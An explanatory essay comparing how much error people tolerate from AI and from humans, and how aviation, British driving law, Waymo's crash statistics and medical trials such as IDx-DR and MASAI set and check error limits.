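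German surgeons were more lenient. *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 161 surgeons. Only 18% wanted a screening program to outperform a specialist with more than 15 years' experience, and 27% wanted this for treatment decisions. All three surveys relied on volunteers, and fewer than one in five of the Australian dermatologists replied.

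Some patients say they expect fewer mistakes from machines than from people. For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was trying out AI in breast cancer screening. The women found a radiologist's mistakes understandable because people make mistakes, but most expected healthcare technology to make none. A few said that neither people nor AI can always be right.

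When patients have to choose between whole packages of care, they seem to care much less about who makes the decision. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked 181 people, most of whom had an eye disease that damages central vision, to rank 13 ways of having their scans read. The options differed in four respects, and the researchers calculated how much each affected the rankings:

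| Feature | Options | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5%, 10% or 20% | 34.4% |
| Second check | None, human or AI | 33.6% |
| Waiting time | One, two or four days | 21.1% |
| First reader | Human or AI | 10.9% |

On average, the participants had almost no preference between a human and an AI as first reader. They also valued a second check by AI nearly as much as one by a person. Based on the sum of the published scores, they would prefer a reader with a 20% error rate and a human check to an unchecked reader with a 5% error rate. That choice makes sense only if the check catches at least three quarters of the errors, which the checkers in many experiments would not.

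This is some evidence against a double standard, but the method assumes that each feature counts independently, so it couldn't show whether patients mind a 20% error rate more when an AI makes the errors. More than half of the respondents also didn't finish the survey, and several found the ranking too difficult.

### What passengers say

The largest differences come from surveys about self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China how acceptable they found various crash risks. One group rated the risks for cars with human drivers, and the other rated them for self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers for the same share of people to accept the risk. About half of the respondents hoped for a risk a hundred times lower than that of current traffic, which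 would make cars about as safe as trains and airliners.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent got similar results for fatal crashes in South Korea. In another experiment, they told Chinese students that a taxi driver or a self-driving car had the average safety record of human drivers. The students found the risk less acceptable with the self-driving car, and the researchers traced this to lower trust rather than to fear.

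American passengers set a high standard for human drivers as well. In the third study of *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,925 people how safe a driver would have to be before they would ride along. On average, a human driver had to be safer than 68% of drivers, and a self-driving car had to be safer than 79%. In their first study, only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

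Part of the reason is that most people think they drive better than average. The typical respondent in the first study believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. When the researchers explained this bias to some participants in the third study, those people rated their own driving lower and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not change significantly.

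### Newer and conflicting evidence

Some recent studies suggest that people don't always judge AI more harshly than they judge other people. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students excused mistakes by human and AI tutors to a similar degree. But they reported only ten mistakes, five for each kind of tutor, and little was at stake. In *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, a British survey of 1,518 people, 82% agreed that AI would reduce the risk of medical error or misdiagnosis, although 66% also named error as a risk of using it. If people expect AI to make fewer mistakes than doctors, then when they set a lower limit on its errors, they may partly be predicting how well it will perform rather than judging how many errors are tolerable.

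Tolerance also depends on what people use AI for. In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026), 24% of 170 respondents considered accuracy extremely important in AI tools for work, compared with 9% for personal use. Most Americans don't share the Swedish women's expectation of flawless technology. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of 1,503 people, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Neither survey covered human mistakes, so neither shows whether people hold AI to a stricter standard than humans.

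### Why a survey can't set the limit

People may demand far stricter safety standards in surveys than they accept in practice. In Liu, Wang and Vincent's survey, the death rate from human-driven cars that half of the South Korean respondents would accept was about an eighth of the actual rate. In China, it was about a ninetieth. Yet many people in both countries travel by car. A regulator who applied these survey answers consistently would have to ban human drivers before self-driving cars.

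People may also prefer the more dangerous option because of how the harm happens. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Their dislike of being hurt by a safety product is understandable, but if failure and harm are equally bad, their choice nearly doubled their risk.

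These attitudes still matter in practice, because a safe car saves no lives if nobody will ride in it. They are also partly reasonable, since a careful driver may well be safer than a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. That gives the careful driver a reason to keep driving, but it doesn't justify keeping the car from a worse driver.

A death is equally bad whether a machine or a person caused it. Anyone who wants a stricter limit for AI therefore has to point to some other difference between AI and people.

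### One flaw in every copy

Two of the Swedish women pointed out that an AI's mistakes could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas one radiologist can miss only a few cancers in a day. Every copy of a program has the same flaws, so one flaw can affect thousands of patients at once.

The average error rate doesn't reveal this danger. Suppose a group of hospitals sees 1,000 patients with cancer every week, and its radiologists miss 5% of the cancers, independently of one another. An AI program misses only 4% in ordinary weeks. But about one week in 50, a faulty software update reaches every hospital, and the program misses 54% until somebody fixes it at the end of the week. Its average miss rate is the same as the radiologists':

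(0.98 × 4%) + (0.02 × 54%) = 5%

| Of 1,000 cancers a week | Radiologists | AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Missed on average | 50 | 50 |
| Missed in an ordinary week | About 50 | About 40 |
| Missed in a week with a faulty update | – | About 540 |
| Chance of more than 100 misses in a given week | Less than one in a billion | 2% |

Over the long run, a patient's risk is the same with either. But for the hospitals, 540 missed cancers in one week would be much harder to deal with than ten extra misses a week for a year, because they would have to recall and treat so many patients at once. If the hospitals tested the program for one ordinary week, they would also probably miss the flaw and conclude that the program was slightly better than their radiologists.

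A stricter limit on the average wouldn't solve the problem, because the program could meet a limit of 2.5% by reducing its ordinary miss rate to 1.4% and still miss 540 cancers in a bad week. Limiting how many patients a single fault can affect would help much more. If one hospital in 20 received each update a week before the others, and staff there noticed the fault in that time, the bad week would have about 65 misses instead of 540.

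Human errors are also correlated. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and the mistaken theory behind radical mastectomy misled a whole profession. A flaw shared by every copy of a program has a single cause, so the provider can correct all the copies at once and hospitals can work out which patients to recall. Correcting a mistaken belief among thousands of doctors may take decades.

But somebody has to notice a flaw in an AI before it can be fixed. Lenskjold and colleagues explain that medical AI devices approved in the US are usually "locked", meaning they don't learn from their mistakes. A locked program isn't affected by fatigue, but it will misread the same X-ray the same way on day 100 as on day one, whereas a radiologist who looks again may see what she missed.

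### Unfamiliar mistakes

The Copenhagen program misread its first patient for no obvious reason, and Lenskjold and colleagues think that fear of unknown errors may partly explain why staff were stricter with AI. Other studies have also found that the kind of mistake affects how people react. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants were more willing to use a chatbot again after it got a fact wrong than after it hallucinated, or made something up. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated AI systems that detect people near trains. The systems' average rating fell by 28.8 points when they missed people in plausible ways and by another 12.3 points when the misses were implausible, so most of the drop came from missing anyone at all.

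A strange mistake can be more harmful than a familiar one if people have learned to compensate for the familiar kind. Suppose a surgeon knows that radiologists often overlook early arthritis. She can order another scan when a patient's pain doesn't match the report. But she hasn't learned to check for a mistake that no radiologist would make.

But unfamiliar mistakes are an advantage when a person and an AI check the same scan, because each can catch what the other overlooked. This argument supports a stricter limit for AI that acts alone than for AI that works alongside a person. The Copenhagen hospital's use of its program fell between the two. The program's makers had intended it as an assistant, but the hospital let it sort patients without immediate supervision, and staff read all the X-rays later.

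### Who answers for a mistake

It is less clear who is to blame when AI misses a cancer than when a radiologist does, because responsibility could fall on the provider, the hospital or the doctor who relied on the output. Some of the Swedish women held the radiologist responsible for the AI's mistakes, while one suggested that even a radiologist's mistake might be due to a flaw in the equipment. In the British pathology survey, 60% of people named lack of accountability as a risk. Liability for machine error was the second greatest concern among the medical specialists in Scheetz's survey, and Pecqueux's surgeons saw ethical and legal problems over liability as the main obstacle to widespread use of AI.

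Unclear responsibility for AI errors is a problem, but a lower error rate doesn't solve it. If a program misses 3% of cancers instead of 6%, fewer patients need compensation, but those who do will find it just as hard to get. A law or contract that states who pays would address the problem directly.

Unsettled liability is an indirect reason to set a stricter limit for AI, at least for a while. Companies that have to pay for their products' mistakes have a strong incentive to prevent them. If nobody can make the provider pay, that incentive is weak, and a strict limit could partly replace it. This argument would no longer hold once courts or legislators had settled who is liable. It would also apply to a human service whose patients could not claim compensation.

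### A margin for uncertainty

People may know much less about a new system's error rate than about their own. Engineers usually deal with uncertainty by adding a safety factor, such as building a beam that can hold twice its expected load. For self-driving cars, there is a case for a factor of 10 to 100.

The case for a factor of ten rests on several uncertainties. Human crash rates vary with the road, the vehicle, the driver's experience and the year, so a car that beats the national average may still be less safe than local drivers. The manufacturer's safety forecast may be too optimistic, and a defect could affect the whole fleet. Crashes by self-driving cars also attract more publicity and possibly larger lawsuits. The factor of 100 allows for error in the forecast. If engineers aim for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver and miss by a factor of ten, the car will still be ten times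 as safe.

So the factor of 100 is a target for designers. Nobody expects them to prove that they have reached it, and they couldn't do so before release. Even showing that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles without a death, and showing that they are ten times as safe takes ten times as many. A regulator who demanded such proof because there was too little evidence would be requiring even more evidence.

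Bad publicity and lawsuits are mostly the company's problem, and they give it a commercial reason to want the margin. Uncertainty about the true death rate gives regulators a reason to want it too, but that uncertainty should shrink as the cars cover more miles. A regulator can allow for it by applying the limit to the upper confidence bound of the death rate rather than to the estimate. The same rule would be fair to both people and AI, and it would be stricter on whichever had less evidence behind it.

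### The cost of waiting

A strict limit on AI errors can lead to more deaths if it blocks a system that is safer than people. A 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves, summarised by Shariff and colleagues, compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Over 30 years, the earlier release would save hundreds of thousands more lives, partly because experience on real roads would help the cars improve faster.

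As a simplified example, suppose that self-driving cars could replace all human drivers at once, and that they are 10% safer than human drivers today and will be 90% safer in 15 years. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. At that rate, releasing the cars today would save 3,700 lives a year, or 55,500 over the 15 years, compared with waiting for the safer version.

Liu, Wang and Vincent object that early crashes could cause a public backlash and put people off the cars. In the example, each year's delay to the better version would mean the cars saved 3,700 people instead of 33,300, or 29,600 more deaths. A two-year delay would mean 59,200 more deaths, slightly more than the early release had prevented. The dispute is largely about whether early release would speed up progress or slow it down, and surveys of people who have never been in a self-driving car can't settle that.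 Kalra and Groves's conclusion also depends on many people riding in the cars, and few people in Shariff's survey would have ridden in one that was only 10% safer.

The argument applies only where AI is better than the people it would replace. It doesn't support accepting the Copenhagen program, which made about as many mistakes as people did. A company would also still need to prove that its product is safer, because an early release saves lives only if the claimed improvement is real.

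### When there are too few doctors

A hospital short of staff may have no radiologist free to read an X-ray promptly. Lenskjold and colleagues defend the Copenhagen program mainly because they expect a shortage of radiologists. The program handles many low-risk knee X-rays, which leaves radiologists more time for complicated scans.

Suppose a department receives 1,000 knee X-rays a month. Its radiologists have time for 800 and misread 12% of them, so 96 patients get a wrong result and 200 get none that month. A program that reads all 1,000 with an error rate of 13% gives 130 patients a wrong result. That is 34 more wrong results, but every patient gets a result. The program does less harm if leaving a patient without a result is more than 17% as bad as giving them a wrong one (34 ÷ 200). The benefit is greater if the radiologists use the time they save on more serious cases.

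A hospital could reasonably decide this is worth it for a knee condition that is painful but not dangerous. The balance would be different for suspected cancer, because a wrong all-clear may stop a patient from seeking further help. A patient who is still waiting at least knows nobody has ruled the cancer out.

However, a shortage of radiologists need not be permanent, because hospitals and governments influence how many there are. A program that fills the gap gives them less reason to hire more. Lenskjold and colleagues also ask whether worse performance would be acceptable just because AI is cheaper. That is harder to defend, because patients take the extra risk and may not share in the savings. A hospital that accepts more errors because of a shortage should be able to show that patients would otherwise wait, and should reconsider the limit once that is no longer true.

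## Error limits in aviation, driving and medicine

Regulators in aviation, driving and medicine have had to decide how often a machine may make a mistake that injures people. Aviation regulators set a numerical limit per flight hour. Britain compares self-driving cars with a careful human driver. In medicine, researchers and regulators usually choose a limit for each product or trial. The fields also differ in how companies show they meet the limit and what they must do after approval.

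### One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours

Manufacturers of large passenger aircraft must make every catastrophic failure "extremely improbable". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour, or 10⁻⁹, and allows milder failures to happen more often:

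| Severity | Example of the effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, such as a loss of all flight controls. It comes from a calculation that British regulators made for Concorde and their later airworthiness rules:

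1. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them resulted from problems with the aircraft's systems, which is one per 10 million hours.
3. New aircraft should do no worse, so all catastrophic system failures together should happen at most once per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. Adding up the risks of every system on an aircraft was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

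The first two steps are based on accident records, but the number 100 is not. The JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the group of European regulators that preceded today's EU agency, says the regulators assumed it "arbitrarily". The choice matters because an aircraft with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have one every million hours, which was the rate of severe accidents of all kinds in the 1960s.

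The accident figures are uncertain too. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter magazine *Vertical*, starts from roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. If that figure is right, aircraft systems caused four accidents per 10 million hours, and the target of one was a fourfold improvement. According to the regulators, however, the target only prevented new aircraft from being worse than old ones.

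The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed under them have had an acceptable safety record. The National Academies cite a 2022 risk so low that someone taking one jet flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. But pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contribute to this safety record, so it isn't proof that 10⁻⁹ was the right number.

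### How engineers show that an aircraft meets the limit

Nobody can test an aircraft for billions of hours, so engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the failure rates of its parts. They first list what each system does and how serious the effects would be if it stopped working or did the wrong thing. For the worst failures, they often draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that could lead to the catastrophe, and then multiply and add the probabilities of those smaller failures.

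The calculation alone is not enough. In an example from the FAA, one part fails four times per million hours, but the failure is hidden and could go unnoticed for 1,000 hours. There is therefore a 0.4% chance that the part has already failed. A second part has a 1-in-4-million chance of failing during a 2.5-hour flight, and losing both would be catastrophic:

0.004 × 0.00000025 = 10⁻⁹

This combination is within the limit, but the design still doesn't comply, because the FAA also requires the chance of such a hidden failure to be no more than one in 1,000. Without that rule, a manufacturer could let aircraft regularly fly with one part broken as long as the other was reliable enough.

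No single failure on an aircraft may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, except in rare cases where the FAA agrees that the failure could never realistically happen. Engineers also have to look for shared causes, such as a fire that could destroy two systems at once, because multiplying the systems' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not satisfy the rule.

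These additional rules make sense because the calculation is less precise than it looks. The FAA accepts values up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" the limit because data on how often parts fail are rarely exact.

The calculation also leaves out most human error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of a pilot's mistakes. If a warning is easy to recognise and the necessary action doesn't overload the crew, engineers may assume that the crew will respond correctly. That assumption is more reasonable for a pilot who has practised responding to an alarm than for somebody supervising an AI. An AI's mistakes often come without a warning, and people in experiments often followed wrong answers even when they could have checked them.

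### Why software has no measured failure rate

Mechanical parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but software fails because of mistakes that were in it from the start. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) explains that nobody can feasibly determine how many errors, or what kinds, remain in a program after testing. Its fault-tree methods therefore don't directly apply to software.

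Regulators instead assess how the software is developed. Developers have to write down everything the system must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished system meets them. The worse the effects of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. The FAA calls this development assurance and uses it for complex systems with too many possible states to test or even list.

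A careful development process is only indirect evidence that software will have a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out that reviewers don't expect to find faults at this stage, and that finding any would cast serious doubt on how the software was developed. The reviews give people confidence that faults are rare, from which they infer that failures will be rare too. Rushby, in *Aircraft Software Certification*, estimates that random testing can measure failure probabilities only down to about one in 10,000 uses. For lower probabilities, regulators rely on inferring rare failures from rare faults.

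Aviation's good record with software is a reason to trust this approach, but the approach is difficult to apply to machine learning. A programmer can trace the lines of code that lower the landing gear back to a written requirement, but a model that recognises runways has no such lines because it learned from examples. The National Academies report that existing safeguards for ordinary software are generally incompatible with models that developers don't build from a specification, and that some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning.

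The National Academies describe a gap between a 5% error rate on images and failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The gap is even larger than it looks because the two figures have different units. If a camera system classifies ten images a second, an error rate of 5% per image means 1,800 errors an hour. Most would be harmless, since the system classifies the same object many times and few mistakes affect the steering. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how often such a system would crash, but it does show that designers can't let one misclassified image cause a disaster.

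The National Academies' committee recommends designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will make mistakes. For example, when the model is uncertain, a car could slow down and take more pictures, or switch to a more reliable backup. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

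### EASA's rules for machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for AI in aviation and published its first formal proposal in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that the proposal covers Level 1 AI, which assists a person, and Level 2 AI, which works together with one. The rules would apply to systems that learn from data, and they deal with AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

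EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. It was still a proposal in June 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to the detailed rules for each part of aviation. In the meantime, companies can use an EASA concept paper that gives guidance on the same two levels.

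Limiting AI to systems that assist or work with people avoids the hardest case, in which a trained model flies the aircraft alone. But the result of the safety calculation then depends on how well people notice the AI's mistakes, which the FAA considers impossible to quantify.

### After an aircraft is approved

Approval comes with continuing duties. If a safety calculation relies on mechanics checking for a hidden failure every 1,000 hours, that inspection can become a legal condition of flying the aircraft. Manufacturers that lack good data on a new system have to make cautious assumptions. They can relax these later if the system's service record justifies it, for instance by inspecting a part less often.

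A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft has to assess how the change affects the original safety case. The result may be a short statement that the old analysis still applies or a new plan for showing that the aircraft is safe. Under rules like these, an airline couldn't install an AI model that receives unannounced updates from its provider every few weeks.

### A careful and competent human driver

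Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with them than without them. The Act does not set a maximum crash rate.

These aims can conflict. A car slightly safer than the average driver would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it might still be less safe than a careful driver. A car as safe as a careful driver could make the roads more dangerous if it tempted people to drive instead of taking the train.

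The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the Road Traffic Act 1988, under which a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. In 2020 the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, asked for opinions on this standard and two alternatives, a car as safe as a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault and a car safer overall than the average human driver. The government preferred the careful and competent standard, which is higher than that of the average driver.

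The "careful and competent" standard is hard to turn into a crash rate because courts use the phrase to judge one person's driving on one occasion, and nobody records how often careful and competent drivers crash. A regulator could try to estimate it. Suppose that drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles and have 30% of the crashes (these figures are invented). The other drivers then have 70% of the crashes on 95% of the miles, so their crash rate is about 26% below average. A self-driving car that was 20% safer than the average driver would not meet the standard. But the estimate depends heavily on which drivers the regulator excludes. For example, a driver who never drinks and drives may still not be competent if they are too slow to notice cyclists.

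Researchers at Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, modelled a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. They then simulated how this driver and Waymo's software would have responded in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. In results that Waymo published in 2022, the model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. Comparing the software with this driver is closer to the British standard than comparing it with average drivers. However, Waymo designed both the model driver and the test, and a simulation of known crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

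In 2025 the government asked for evidence on its safety principles, including how to interpret the standard. It planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. A company will need authorisation before its cars can legally drive themselves, and will remain responsible for how they drive. The Act requires the government to monitor the cars' performance against the principles and publish yearly reports. The government can fine companies, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

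### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers

The best evidence on how driverless cars perform in use comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, studied its cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the study after peer review, but the researchers worked for Waymo. They found large reductions compared with human drivers:

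| Type of crash | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Collision between vehicles at an intersection, with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Collision between vehicles at an intersection, with an airbag deployed | 91% | 76% to 98% |

The human baseline came from police records of crashes in the same areas. The researchers adjusted it for where Waymo's cars drive most, and raised the human rate of injury crashes to account for crashes not reported to the police.

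That last adjustment makes little difference to the largest reductions, although critics can question it. If the researchers assumed that a third of human injury crashes go unreported, but in fact all are reported, the reduction in injuries from intersection crashes would fall from 96% to 94%.

The choice of human drivers matters more, because the baseline represents all drivers, including drunk ones, and so doesn't show whether Waymo meets the British standard. If careful drivers have half the average rate of serious crashes, Waymo's 85% reduction would fall to 70% when measured against them. Under the same assumption, Waymo would have 22% more serious crashes than careful drivers at the bottom of the confidence interval. The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than the average driver on these roads, but weaker evidence that they have fewer than a careful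 driver.

Average drivers also have older cars than Waymo's. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re accounted for this in a 2024 study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers. They had 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo took part in this study too, and the results apply only to the cities, roads and weather in which Waymo's cars drove.

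A distance of 56.7 million miles is too short to judge Waymo's death rate. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper confidence bound on their death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million miles, over which human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths.

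It can be hard to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's software almost certainly didn't cause that death, but statistics for human drivers include many who weren't at fault, so leaving it out would make the comparison unfair. If the death counts, Waymo would need 435 million miles with no other deaths to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers, rather than 275 million miles with no deaths at all.

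Inferring the death rate from the injury rate is also risky. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that fewer minor crashes need not mean fewer deaths. Many minor crashes happen at low speed in traffic, while deaths more often involve high speeds or unusual situations. The fall in serious injuries is more relevant because the crashes that cause them are more like fatal ones, but it is also the least precise result in the table.

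Waymo's cars were on American roads before anyone had this evidence. The National Academies note that the FAA usually gets involved early in the development of a new system, while the American road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. They want manufacturers to show that their systems are safe enough before broad use, instead of regulators investigating after accidents. The road regulator does require companies to report crashes and can demand recalls. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, so injury statistics would not have revealed the fault.

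### Fixed performance goals in eye screening

Medical regulators rarely set one error limit for a whole field. A company or research team usually chooses a limit for a particular use and runs a trial to see if the product meets it. The limit can be a performance goal, a fixed score that the researchers choose before they see any results.

IDx-DR, an American program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, had to meet such goals. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness. Staff in an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. In 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make this kind of decision without a doctor interpreting the images.

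*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics. The researchers could fully analyse the results for 819 of them. An independent centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. The goals were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%, and the system achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. Abràmoff had founded the company that made it.

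About 24% of the people analysed had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the program would miss about 31 of the 240 who had it and refer about 71 of the 760 who didn't. Abràmoff and colleagues compare this miss rate, about one case in eight, with earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly found only a third to three quarters of cases. Many people with diabetes also don't get their recommended eye examinations, so the realistic alternative to the program is often no test.

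Those are good reasons to accept an imperfect test, but they don't explain why the goal was 85% rather than 80% or 90%. The two goals reflect a judgement about how to balance missed disease against unnecessary referrals. They are also easier to meet than they look, since the 95% confidence interval for the program's sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, and the trial therefore did not rule out a true sensitivity below 85%.

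### A margin for missed cancers in breast screening

A second method is to choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest amount by which the AI may be worse than current care and still count as acceptable. Researchers then compare the two and check whether the confidence interval for the difference rules out the AI being worse by more than the margin. This takes more evidence than finding no significant difference, because a small trial can easily miss a large difference.

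The Swedish MASAI trial used this method for breast cancer screening, randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each woman's risk, and two radiologists read only the mammograms with the highest scores, while one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Radiologists in the AI group did about 44% fewer readings.

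The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some are tumours that the readers missed, and others grew quickly after the screening. They are a good measure of harm because women with these cancers leave the clinic believing they are healthy. The margin was 20%, so the trial had to show that the AI group's rate of interval cancers was less than 1.2 times the standard group's rate.

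Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the standard group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, because the top of the interval was just below the limit of 1.2. By a simple calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed it over. Such a rare outcome is hard to measure precisely, even in a trial of this size. If both groups had had the same rate, the interval would have reached about 1.35 and the trial would have failed.

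The 20% margin is small in absolute terms, permitting about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women at the standard group's rate. The reason to accept any increase is that AI saves radiologists a great deal of work, which matters when there are too few of them. No experiment can determine how many extra interval cancers are acceptable in return for that saving, so a health service with plenty of radiologists could reasonably insist on a smaller margin.

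Health services don't have to make that trade on these results, because the AI group had fewer interval cancers and higher sensitivity. Some of the extra cancers the AI helped find might never have caused harm, so some women could have had unnecessary treatment. The trial used one AI system in one country, and radiologists always made the decision, so it doesn't support letting the AI read mammograms alone.

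### How the FDA handles monitoring and updates

The FDA judges each medical AI device by its intended use and has no general error limit comparable to aviation's 10⁻⁹. Most devices reach the market as equivalents of an existing one, so a performance goal that the FDA accepted for one product can influence what later products have to achieve. For example, IDx-DR opened a new category of device, and later competitors could seek approval by comparison with it.

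Updates are a particular problem for AI, because companies can often improve a model by training it on new data, but an improvement for most patients can make the model worse for others. Normally, a company needs fresh approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, from December 2024, recommends three parts:

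- The company describes the changes it intends to make.
- It explains how it will develop and test each change, and what results the new version must achieve.
- It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

The company can then make the planned changes without a new application. For example, an eye-screening company might plan to support a new camera and promise to release the update only if sensitivity stays above 85% on a fixed set of test images. Screening for a new disease would be outside the plan and need a new application. The company therefore commits to an acceptance threshold before it sees how the update performs, as it would with a performance goal in a trial. But the test can gradually become too easy if the same images are reused, because developers may learn what works on them.

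Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. These reports probably leave out many missed diagnoses, because those often go unnoticed. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encourages companies to plan how they will monitor an AI device's performance in use and respond if it deteriorates. Checking a sample of the AI's negative results would help find missed diagnoses, but it takes staff time, which many hospitals bought the AI to save.

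### Measurement, convention and judgement

All four limits combine facts about past performance with choices that nobody could have derived from those facts:

| Limit | Measurement behind it | Convention | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour | Accident rates in the 1960s | 100 equal shares, rounded to powers of ten | New systems should be no more dangerous than old ones |
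| As safe as a careful and competent driver | None for careful drivers, only for drivers in general | A phrase from traffic law | Which drivers count as careful and competent |
| IDx-DR's 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | Studies of how much eye specialists miss | Round numbers | How to balance missed disease against needless referrals |
| MASAI's 20% margin | The usual rate of interval cancers | 95% confidence | How many extra cancers less work for radiologists could justify |

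The 10⁻⁹ limit looks the most exact, but it depends on one of the most arbitrary assumptions. It also looks much stricter than other limits partly because it covers only one type of failure. The original target for all catastrophic system failures combined was 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The American road death rate is about three times that, at roughly 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour. However, a single air disaster can kill hundreds of people, and modern airliners have a much better safety record than the old target required.

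Convention has some advantages. Aircraft manufacturers have known for decades what they have to show, and a company can't argue for a looser limit for each new product. The limit has lasted because a strict set of design rules supports it. A regulator who copied the number for a trained AI model without those rules would have a demanding target but no practical way to check whether the model met it.

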